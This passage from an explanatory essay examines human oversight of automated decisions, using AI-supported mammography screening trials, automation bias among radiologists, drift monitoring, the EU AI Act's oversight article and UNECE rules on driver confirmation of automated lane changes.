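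Changing a regulated product is harder because the evidence the regulator reviewed applies to a particular version of the algorithm. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on certain future changes, in a predetermined change control plan. For a biopsy model, a useful plan would specify how far the manufacturer may shift the reported risks, which new cases it must test the changes on, and the highest acceptable miss rate. It should also require testing on lesions with risks near 2%, since a change could improve average performance while making the reports worse for those lesions. A hospital that finds an error the plan doesn't cover should report it to the manufacturer and, in the meantime, protect patients by lowering its biopsy threshold or switching the model off.

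Switching off the model is the right response if it ranks lesions poorly, if its error differs between groups of patients in ways that nobody can yet measure, or if too few outcomes are available to test a correction. The hospital should then call back patients whose lesions the model placed just below the threshold, because switching it off does not help those already waiting for a six-month scan. Apart from these callbacks, switching off the model is less disruptive than withdrawing a coding agent that has taken over a team's work, because the doctors were already making the decisions.

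Too many false alarms can end a product's use, just as missed cancers can. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* describes an earlier skin device that was discontinued because it cleared only 10% of harmless lesions and led to unnecessary biopsies. DermaSensor cleared 21% in its main study, and Nevisense, a device for dermatologists that remains on the market, cleared 34% when used to detect melanoma. The studies included different patients, so these figures can't be used to rank the three devices, but they suggest that a very low miss rate isn't enough to keep a product in use if nearly every patient gets a positive result.

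## Medical screening: when AI replaces a reader

A biopsy recommendation is about a lesion that already looks suspicious, but most screening mammograms are normal. Radiologists find cancer in about six of every 1,000 women they screen. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, and women with suspicious findings are recalled for more tests. The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an estimate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries have too few breast radiologists and would like to know which readings they can drop.

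Software that scores each mammogram for risk can help decide how many radiologists read it. A programme might send low-scoring images to one radiologist instead of two, let the software replace the second radiologist, or issue a normal result that nobody checks. A programme can also use the software to add readers. In a UK study called GEMINI, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, radiologists made their decision without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against recalling a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers looked again.

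### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups in the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after reading the image themselves.

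| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, with only seven more false alarms.

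The last row, interval cancers, matters most for safety. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the AI group passed narrowly, with an upper bound of 1.18 against a limit of 1.20. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as fewer missed cancers. The AI group did have 11 fewer interval cancers, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

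Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This measure can overstate the benefit of screening, because it counts every cancer found, including any that would never have caused harm. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Many of the other 65 were probably cancers that the next screening round would have found, and earlier treatment may help those women, but others may never have needed treatment. Low-grade in situ cancers, which are among the most likely to be harmless, didn't increase. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100.

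The trial removed the second reader from most mammograms while also giving the remaining reader a score and, for some images, marks. A hospital that used the scores to drop second readings but didn't show readers the marks would be using a method the trial didn't test.

### Normal tags and a safety net: the PRAIM study

The German PRAIM study kept both radiologists. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. Software from the company Vara tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software had rated it among the most suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

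In the AI group of 260,739 women, this alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases and eventually recalled 541 women, of whom 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the group. Eisemann and colleagues believe these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

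After statistical adjustment, screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI. Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern in this study than in MASAI.

The adjustment matters a great deal because PRAIM didn't assign women at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged images in the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, which left the control group with a higher share of suspicious images. The researchers learned of this during data collection and changed their analysis to correct for it.

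Before the correction, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalls were 44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000. The correction more than doubled the gain in detection and changed the recall rate with AI from higher to slightly lower than the rate without it. Eisemann and colleagues also tested their method on a placebo comparison, where the true effect should be zero, and found a difference of 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%). That estimate is reassuring, but the interval is too wide to rule out a bias large enough to account for much of the 17.6% gain. MASAI is stronger evidence than PRAIM that AI support finds more cancers, but PRAIM shows how radiologists at many sites use it.

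### Choosing the thresholds

Neither study based its thresholds on how much harm a missed cancer does. Transpara's makers calibrated its scores so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each value from 1 to 10. Requiring two readers for a score of 10 therefore meant planning to read about a tenth of mammograms twice. Lång and colleagues had evidence for this threshold, since 87–90% of the cancers found at screening in earlier studies had scored 10. They also used the scores in their own screening population to set a threshold of 9.8 for the riskiest 1%. They told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

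Vara's software produces a score between 0 and 1. Its thresholds, based on earlier German screening data, were meant to tag 60% of mammograms as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In use, it tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists similar choices in other studies. One simulation used one threshold that would exclude about half of all examinations from human reading and a second that would produce as many consensus meetings as ordinary double reading.

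Setting a threshold by workload makes staffing easy to plan, but it doesn't measure how many cancers might be missed with fewer readings. The MASAI figures allow a rough estimate. If the extra cancers that a second reader finds are as likely to score 10 as other screen-detected cancers (about 88%), dropping the second reader for lower scores would miss about one cancer for every 17,600 readings saved.

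That is probably too optimistic, because cancers that one radiologist misses are harder to see. In the earlier studies, only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10. At that rate, the programme would miss one cancer for about every 3,800 readings saved. Even this compares well with giving everyone two readers, which takes 2,300 second readings to find one extra cancer. MASAI's detection rate rose overall, so the scores and marks seem to have more than made up for the missed cancers.

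### Mammograms that nobody reads

In a Spanish study published in March 2026, mammograms that the AI system Transpara rated low-risk counted as normal without a human reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the results for 31,301 women. The strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more for each extra cancer detected. Allegretto reports that the recall rate met the study's noninferiority test, but the researchers state in their own abstract that it didn't.

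The extra cancers must have been found in the images that radiologists still read, so the overall gain doesn't show that the other images were safe to skip. The researchers almost certainly applied both strategies to the same women, because the 95% interval for the gain in detection (6.6% to 24.4%) is too narrow for two separate groups of this size. In that case, radiologists read every mammogram, including those the AI strategy would have skipped, which makes the comparison less of a real-world test.

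PRAIM gives a better idea of how many cancers would be missed if radiologists didn't read the mammograms that software tags as normal. Radiologists using the AI viewer diagnosed cancer in 20 of the 154,891 women with such mammograms, or about one in 7,700. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read those mammograms, the gain in detection fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls were 15% lower than in the control group. But the 20 cancers don't include any that both the software and the radiologists missed, which will appear only as interval cancers or in the next screening round.

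England is testing software as a replacement for the second reader at 30 sites, a more cautious arrangement because a person still reads each mammogram (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The £10 million trial began in November and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). An earlier simulation with Google's software suggested that this arrangement would cut reading time by 32% and find 17.7% more cancers (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*).

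### Eye scans and chest X-rays without a reader

Software already issues results on its own in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a test of the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software checks whether the images are good enough. If they aren't, it gives no result, and the staff member tries again, dilating the pupils if necessary. Once the images are good enough, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

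The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It could give a result for 96.1% of participants. Refusing poor images is a form of Chow's reject option, and it is safe only if someone examines the patients turned away. If refused patients had the disease as often as everyone else and none of them saw a specialist, the effective detection rate would fall from 87.2% to about 84%. A clinic should refer these patients to a specialist and track the refusal rate, since a dirty lens or a poorly trained operator would raise it.

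Software can report normal chest X-rays on its own and leave the rest to a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, found that software could handle an average of 42.3% of X-rays without a radiologist, and 54.8% in a real-world sample of more than half a million. Results ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, mainly because some samples contained far more sick patients than others. A hospital with many seriously ill patients can therefore expect to save less work than a screening clinic.

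The software's average sensitivity was 97.8%. If 300 of every 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, it would wrongly clear about seven. The review gives a range of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists' sensitivity, but that varies greatly with their experience and the disease, so the comparison doesn't show that the software would do better on the same patients. The average also counts an old scar the same as an early tumour, and a hospital should want to know which kinds of abnormality were among the seven missed.

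### Automation bias among radiologists

A radiologist who just agrees with the software adds little protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the best-known experiment on this, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct BI-RADS category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment did not compare these results with readings made without suggestions, so some of the gap may exist because the images with wrong suggestions were harder.

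In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with marks from AI software and once without. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without the software. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. The very experienced readers may have resisted the software's errors better than those in the mammography experiment because they could inspect the marked spot, whereas a suggested category gives readers nothing specific to check.

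Experiments also differ from screening in how often they show disease. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how a high rate of cancer affects readers, using a set of mammograms in which half came from women with cancer. In real screening, radiologists expect nearly every image to be normal, which should make a false all-clear easier to accept.

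The MASAI radiologists did resist false alarms, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false positives. False reassurance is harder to measure, but PRAIM's results hint at it. Among mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 women when neither reader used the AI viewer, and 20 in 154,891 when at least one did. At the first rate, they would have found about 36 in the second group. The tag may have made them less careful, although the numbers are small and radiologists chose which images to read with the viewer. Even if the tag made radiologists miss 16 cancers, the safety net found far more.

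### How drift becomes visible

Risk scores can drift when a clinic replaces a scanner, a vendor updates its software, or the mix of women being screened changes. If scores drift downwards, fewer women get a second reader, and radiologists are likely to recall fewer women and find fewer cancers. The table uses rates from MASAI's AI group and the sample-size formula from the section on calibration, with the same 5% error rates.

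| Sign | Usual level | Women needed to detect a 20% change | When the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share scoring 10 | 7.2% | about 3,200 | The same day |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | about 11,000 | Within weeks |
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 per 1,000 | about 38,000 | After biopsies, within months |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | about 190,000 | After one to two years or more |

The share of high scores is by far the quickest warning, but it doesn't show the cause. In MASAI, 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, against a calibration target of about 10%. The Swedish women may simply have had a lower risk than the population used for calibration. Similarly, when researchers ran Google's software on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in England, without letting it affect care, the scores were distributed differently from before and the threshold needed recalibration.

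A stable share can also be misleading. If the scores became random, a tenth of women could still score 10, but most cancers would be in the other nine tenths. A programme should therefore also track how many of the cancers it finds had low scores. That requires someone to read the low-scoring images, so a programme that leaves them unread would need radiologists to read a random sample. The sample would have to be large, because at PRAIM's rate of one cancer in 7,700 tagged mammograms, reading 10,000 would find only one or two.

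If only one scanner is affected, the programme can reset the threshold for that scanner. Suppose its share of high scores falls from 10% to 6% after an update. Staff can use its recent scores to find the threshold that again selects the top 10%. This restores the number of second readings, but it is only appropriate if the scanner is still used for a similar group of women. If they are now younger and have fewer cancers, 6% may be right.

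When the cause is unclear, or the score has become worse at ranking images, restoring double reading is safer. In MASAI, the 0.7% of mammograms that the software failed to score automatically got double reading. Restoring it for everyone would be much harder, because standard reading takes 79% more readings than MASAI's AI-supported reading. A programme that has cut its staff to match the lower workload couldn't switch back in a week, so it should keep enough radiologists available or arrange for other hospitals to help.

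If nobody can tell which scores to trust, the programme should suspend the software and re-read the stored images from the affected period, starting with those that no radiologist has seen. A fall below a minimum detection rate can trigger the suspension, but the minimum must be high enough to catch a serious drop. MASAI's safety analysis required a detection rate above 3 per 1,000. The standard group's rate at that point was 5.1 per 1,000, so detection could have fallen by about 40% without crossing the limit. A programme that already knows its normal rate can set a much higher minimum.

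### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. The oversight measures should fit the risk, the system's autonomy, and the setting.

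Article 14 requires two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each result. It therefore doesn't clearly rule out leaving mammograms unread, although a right to reverse a result has little practical value if nobody looks at the image. A programme could argue that it meets the oversight requirement by monitoring scores, sampling unread images and being ready to restore human reading. MASAI's arrangement would be easier to defend, since a radiologist sees every mammogram and can overrule the score.

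AI that forms part of a medical device generally counts as high-risk under EU law if the device needs certification by an outside body. The high-risk rules for such AI were due to apply in August 2027, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Screening software therefore has until then to meet Article 14, though it must already comply with the EU's rules on medical devices.

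## Lane changes: driver confirmation and automatic manoeuvres

A car that made ten lane changes a day, each with a 96% chance of success, would fail 146 times a year. If each failure were a collision, the chance of success would have to be far higher. Suppose staying behind a slow lorry costs the driver ten cents' worth of time, and a failed lane change costs $20,000 on average. By the break-even formula, changing lanes is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 200,000, a success threshold of 99.9995%. At that threshold, the same car would fail about once in 55 years.

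A carmaker could test such a claim with a large fleet. By the rule of three, it would need about 600,000 lane changes without a failure, which 10,000 cars would make in six days. The European rules for automated lane changes set minimum distances, time limits and requirements for the driver's attention, but they don't require a probability.

These rules come from UNECE, a UN commission whose vehicle regulations also apply in Japan and many other countries. Three of the rules cover lane changes.

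| | Regulation 79 | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver | The driver | The system, until it asks the driver to take over |
| Who starts a lane change | The driver | The driver or, since 2025, the system | The system |
| If the driver does nothing | The car stays in its lane | The car drops a lane change that needs confirmation, but makes one that needs only notice | The car changes lanes |

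### From the decision to the movement

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. When a car with such a system catches up with a lorry on a motorway, the system may propose a lane change only if there is a good reason, and its sensors must cover the front, side and rear. It also checks that the driver is paying attention and that the target lane is clear.

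The indicator then normally flashes for at least three seconds before a front tyre crosses the lane marking. If the system needs the driver's confirmation and doesn't get it, the car stays in its lane. Even after the driver confirms, the system must check that the target lane is still free and the reason for moving still exists. A coding agent, by contrast, usually runs a command once the user approves the permission prompt.

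The second check matters because the gap can shrink during the wait. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and another approaches from behind at 130 km/h, the other car gains 25 m in three seconds. A gap of 60 m when the driver confirmed would be 35 m when the car began to cross the line.

A driver's decision to change lanes goes out of date if the car waits too long to act on it, so the regulations limit the delay. Under Regulation 79, the driver starts the lane change, for example with the indicator, and the car must begin moving across within five seconds. In 2019 carmakers proposed a two-step version in which the driver would have seven seconds to take a second deliberate action. The Netherlands objected that seven seconds was too long when the existing limit was five, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The approaching car in the example would gain 42 m in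 five seconds and 58 m in seven.

If the system cancels a lane change, Regulation 171 requires it to alert the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Cancelling is easy before the car crosses the line, but once the car is halfway across, returning to the old lane may be more dangerous than finishing the change, because the driver behind may already have moved up to fill the space.

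### The critical distance

Regulation 79 sets the minimum gap to a car approaching in the target lane with a formula for the critical distance:

S = (v_r − v) × t_B + (v_r − v)² / (2a) + v × t_G

Here v_r is the speed of the approaching car and v the speed of the car changing lanes. The approaching driver starts braking after a delay t_B of 0.4 seconds, at a rate a of 3 m/s². After braking, the gap must still equal the distance the car changing lanes travels in t_G, which is one second.

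A car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) closes on one travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) at 8.33 m/s. It gains 3.3 m before its driver brakes and another 11.6 m while braking. Adding the final one-second gap of 27.8 m gives a critical distance of 42.7 m.

Regulation 171 states the same test in words, but allows the 0.4-second delay only if the system has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least a second while the car was drifting towards the line. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds, presumably because the driver behind has had less time to notice. The table gives the gap required when the other car approaches at 130 km/h.

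| Speed of the car changing lanes | Gap with a 0.4 s delay | Gap with a 1.4 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 87 m | 107 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 74 m |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 51 m |
| 120 km/h | 36 m | 39 m |

About two thirds of the 43 m is the gap that must remain after braking, so a lane change that fails the test doesn't necessarily end in a crash. If the gap were only 30 m, the approaching driver could brake at the same rate and avoid a collision, but would end up unpleasantly close, 15 m or about half a second behind. So a success rate of 0.96 could be tolerable if success meant leaving the full legal gap, but terrible if it meant avoiding a crash.

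### Cars that the sensors can't see

When the sensors detect no traffic in the target lane, Regulation 171's test assumes that a car is approaching just beyond the range of the rear sensors, at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. Regulation 79 requires a rear range of at least 55 m, according to wording that Law Insider reproduces. With that range and a limit of 130 km/h, a system would pass the test only at about 85 km/h or more. If the car were stuck behind a lorry at 80 km/h, the system could not change lanes without longer-range sensors.

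The assumption is too optimistic on a German motorway without a speed limit. Suppose the rear range is 60 m and a car is approaching at 180 km/h just beyond it. If the car ahead pulls out at 100 km/h, the approaching driver would have to brake at 4.8 m/s² or more to avoid hitting it. An amendment to Regulation 157, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, addresses this by limiting ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

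### The probability behind the distance

A system has to estimate the speeds and distances in the formula, so there is some uncertainty about whether a gap passes the legal test. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and its sensors show another car 50 m behind, approaching at 130 km/h. That gap is long enough if the other car is going no faster than about 137 km/h. If the errors in measured speed follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, there is about a 93% chance that the gap is long enough.

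For 99.9% confidence, the system would have to allow for a speed of about 145 km/h and require 59 m, which is 17 m more than the formula gives for the measured speed. The carmaker can thus turn a required confidence level into a safety margin that an inspector can measure on a test track.

The margin depends on how accurately the carmaker has estimated the sensor error. If the standard deviation were really 10 km/h, a gap of 59 m would be enough only 94% of the time. The system would be overconfident even though it never reported a probability. An inspector who tested it in good weather might not notice.

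A large margin also makes lane changes harder in dense traffic. The Regulation 79 formula already requires gaps that rarely occur there, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a proposal that would have let carmakers use their own formula. Human drivers often accept smaller gaps. A May 2026 draft change to Regulation 171 would let systems depart from the test at speeds up to 60 km/h if the carmaker explains why to the approval authority, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A lower standard makes some sense at low speeds, where mistakes usually do less damage, but a separate explanation from each carmaker is harder for outsiders to check than one formula.

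A fixed distance also stops the system from taking more risk when a lane change is more useful to the driver. If missing an exit costs the driver $5, the break-even formula would allow a failure rate of 1 in 4,000, 50 times the rate for overtaking the lorry. But the people in the other car would bear much of the cost of a crash, and they gain nothing if the driver makes the exit.

### Confirmation or three seconds' notice

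The original Regulation 171 distinguishes three kinds of manoeuvre: those the driver commands without being asked, those the system proposes and starts only once the driver confirms, and those the system starts after giving the driver enough notice to react. The second kind requires prior approval, while the third gives the driver a right of veto, much as Devin waits thirty seconds before carrying out a plan so the user can object.

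Under the original text, the system was to give at least three seconds' notice "where possible" of manoeuvres that it started itself. UNECE had left most of the rules for these manoeuvres blank. It later adopted an amendment removing references to them because, GlobalAutoRegs says, they could be misinterpreted. The next version, the 01 series, added provisions for these manoeuvres and for driving without repeated requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). This version took effect on 26 September 2025 (United Nations (2025)).

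*Who Is in Control?*, a post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, describes the notice in the 01 series as a continuous visual warning lasting at least three seconds, with sound or vibration, before the car moves sideways. The driver doesn't have to confirm the manoeuvre but must be able to reject or override it. The post is an unofficial summary, so carmakers should check the details in the regulation.

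Three seconds gives the driver little time to veto a lane change. At 100 km/h the car covers 83 m in that time, while the driver has to notice the signal, check the mirror, judge the speed of approaching traffic and decide whether to object. A veto is most useful before the car crosses the line, but the driver can still steer back after the three seconds are up. Regulation 171 limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift five kilograms.

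Under Regulation 157, the driver doesn't make the decision, and UNECE says the activated system performs the driving task instead of the driver. The original version limited the system to 60 km/h and to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Later versions allow higher speeds and lane changes. If the system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car.

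Ten seconds is too long for a decision about a particular gap, since the approaching car in the example would gain 83 m in that time. A system that has low confidence in a lane change should stay in its lane, which usually has little downside. The decision is harder when the lane is ending or blocked, and a driverless car may then need help from remote staff.

### Checking that the driver is attentive

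Both confirmation and a veto depend on the driver watching. For ordinary lane keeping, UNECE (2019) requires only that Regulation 79 systems detect whether the driver is holding the wheel. Regulation 171 also requires the system to monitor where the driver is looking. The table shows the latest time each step may happen if the driver never responds.

| | Regulation 79, hands off the wheel | Regulation 171, hands off the wheel | Regulation 171, eyes off the road |
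|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the eyes are on the road | 5 seconds |
| Stronger warning | 30 seconds | 15 to 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Final response | Lane keeping switches off at 60 seconds | The car begins a safe stop at 25 to 30 seconds | The car begins a safe stop at 18 seconds |

The figures for Regulation 171 come from its original version, and the 01 series allows some systems to skip the hands-on requests.

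A system under Regulation 171 may not start a manoeuvre while it is giving one of these warnings. But the driver can look away for five seconds before a warning is due, which is longer than the three seconds' notice of a lane change. The regulation also bars a manoeuvre if the system detects that the driver is disengaged. This should prevent the car from changing lanes while the driver reads a message, but only if the system detects this quickly. A draft from May 2026 would clarify the timing of this check, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and would require carmakers to describe what the car does if the driver stops paying attention during the manoeuvre.

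Cameras can't tell whether a driver who is looking ahead is thinking about the road, as UNECE acknowledges. UNECE also warns that drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it gets better. After many good lane changes, a driver has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### Tesla, GM, Ford and the IIHS criterion

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they have had more freedom to decide who starts a lane change. Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot originally required the driver to confirm each lane change it proposed. In April 2019 Tesla added a setting that let drivers turn the confirmation off. GM's Super Cruise at first changed lanes only when the driver tapped the indicator, and GM added automatic lane changes for its 2022 models. Ford's BlueCruise also began with lane changes on request and later gained automatic ones.

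All three companies have therefore moved from prior approval towards a right of veto. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, favours prior approval. Its ratings of partly automated driving systems, first published in 2024, include a criterion that the driver must start or confirm every automated lane change. A lane change that is legal under the 01 series of Regulation 171 can fail this criterion. The ratings may influence buyers, but they aren't law.

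Requiring confirmation is plausibly useful, since drivers who have to approve a lane change at least know that the car is about to make one. But there is little direct evidence that it keeps them attentive. A tap on the indicator doesn't show that the driver looked in the mirror. At ten lane changes a day, a driver would tap it 3,650 times a year and, if one proposal in 10,000 were dangerous, would encounter a dangerous one about every three years.

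Drivers may well be more careful than the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, since drivers have much more to lose and can see the danger themselves, but they have only seconds to decide.

A better system would accept the confirmation only if the driver has just looked at the relevant mirror. The eye-tracking camera could check this, and Regulation 171 already lets the system ask drivers to check their mirrors. A carmaker could test this by randomly assigning cars to plain confirmation, confirmation with a mirror check, or notice without confirmation. It should compare how often drivers look before the car moves and how often they stop a bad lane change, because the number of confirmations would mostly reflect habit.

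### Signs of faulty judgement

Crashes are the clearest sign of a bad lane change, but they are rare. Hard braking by the vehicle behind is much more common, and the car's rear sensors can measure it. Suppose one lane change in 500 makes another driver brake harder than 3 m/s², while one in 200,000 causes a crash. With the 5% error rates used earlier, detecting a 20% rise in hard braking would take about 150,000 lane changes, compared with about 59 million for a 20% rise in crashes. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten lane changes a day, would need a day and a half to detect the rise in hard braking and more than a year and a half to detect the rise in crashes.

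Hard braking is still an imperfect proxy for crashes, because the driver behind may brake for some other reason, or swerve instead. The carmaker should examine a sample of the recordings to see how often the lane change caused the braking, and check whether the rate of hard braking rises and falls with the rate of crashes.

Cancelled lane changes and driver overrides can also reveal problems, but both are ambiguous. A system that often cancels may be choosing gaps badly or may be appropriately cautious. A driver may override because there is a car in the blind spot or because they have changed their mind about the route. As with actions that a reviewer rejects, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The carmaker can partly work this out by using the recorded speeds and distances to calculate whether the approaching car would have had to brake harder than the rule allows.

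Regulation 171 requires carmakers to report a serious crash to the approval authority as soon as practical if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. A crash is serious if it injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off the car's airbags or similar restraints. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, uses a 30-second window for its own reporting rule. Neither rule is likely to capture a crash between two other cars after one of them brakes for an automated lane change, because the car that changed lanes may drive on undamaged.

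Regulation 171 also requires carmakers to report at least once a year. The original list of reportable data covers serious crashes, distance driven, system failures and cases where the driver stopped responding. It doesn't include the number of lane changes or how many the driver overrode, so an authority couldn't use it to calculate a failure rate per lane change. Amendments proposed in April 2026 include changes to the tracking of manoeuvres that the system starts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The most useful addition would be a count of all lane changes, broken down by whether the driver or the system started them.

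In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which the driver has to supervise, covering about 2.9 million cars. The reported problems included lane changes into lanes for oncoming traffic. Checking for a gap in the traffic behind the car would not catch such an error, because the system has chosen the wrong lane.

### Updates, restrictions and a return to confirmation

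The right fix for lane-change errors depends on what the system misjudges. If it underestimates the speed of approaching cars, the carmaker should increase the required gap. Asking the driver to confirm would help less, because few people can tell in a mirror whether a car is 43 m or 51 m away. Confirmation works better for mistakes that are obvious from the driver's seat, such as moving into a closed lane.

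In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving. One of the listed problems was how the system changed lanes to leave a turn-only lane and continue straight ahead. As with many recalls of driving software, Tesla sent the correction over the internet, so most cars could receive it without a workshop visit.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their driver warnings, because the controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot might not prevent misuse. NHTSA opened another inquiry the following April into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it had crashed. More warnings won't keep drivers attentive if they learn to satisfy them without watching the road.

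In Europe, a carmaker must notify the approval authority when it modifies an approved type of vehicle, and the authority decides whether the change needs new tests. If the carmaker has to correct a fault after a serious crash, the authority that receives the report must tell the other authorities. The annual report must separate results from before and after a significant update, so that good results from the old software don't hide a problem in the new version.

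A carmaker investigating a fault can restrict automatic lane changes to roads, speeds or weather where the system still works well. It can also go back to requiring driver confirmation, or switch automatic lane changes off and leave lane keeping on. The last option is only a small inconvenience, because drivers can still change lanes themselves.

Regulation 171 also requires the system to become unavailable if the car has begun a safe stop more than once because the driver didn't respond. It must stay unavailable until the driver next starts the car. This is a sensible rule for any system that depends on a human veto. A coding agent could similarly stop acting alone if its user has stopped reading the warnings.

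### Rule changes in 2026

In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles approved another version of Regulation 171, the 02 series, which extends hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, Norway objected that these extensions might make driver assistance too similar to automated driving. A driver whose hands are off the wheel while the car starts lane changes itself may well feel like a passenger, but is still legally responsible.

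China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the group that drafted the changes replied that each new version added uses for the technology and wasn't meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. This doesn't answer the question, because the case for giving a system more autonomy should rest on how it performed with less autonomy. The chair said the working party would welcome safety data from any delegation.

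UNECE's members adopted the 02 series in June 2026, along with a separate regulation for fully automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). The 01 series came into force about six months after adoption, so the 02 series may come into force around the end of 2026.

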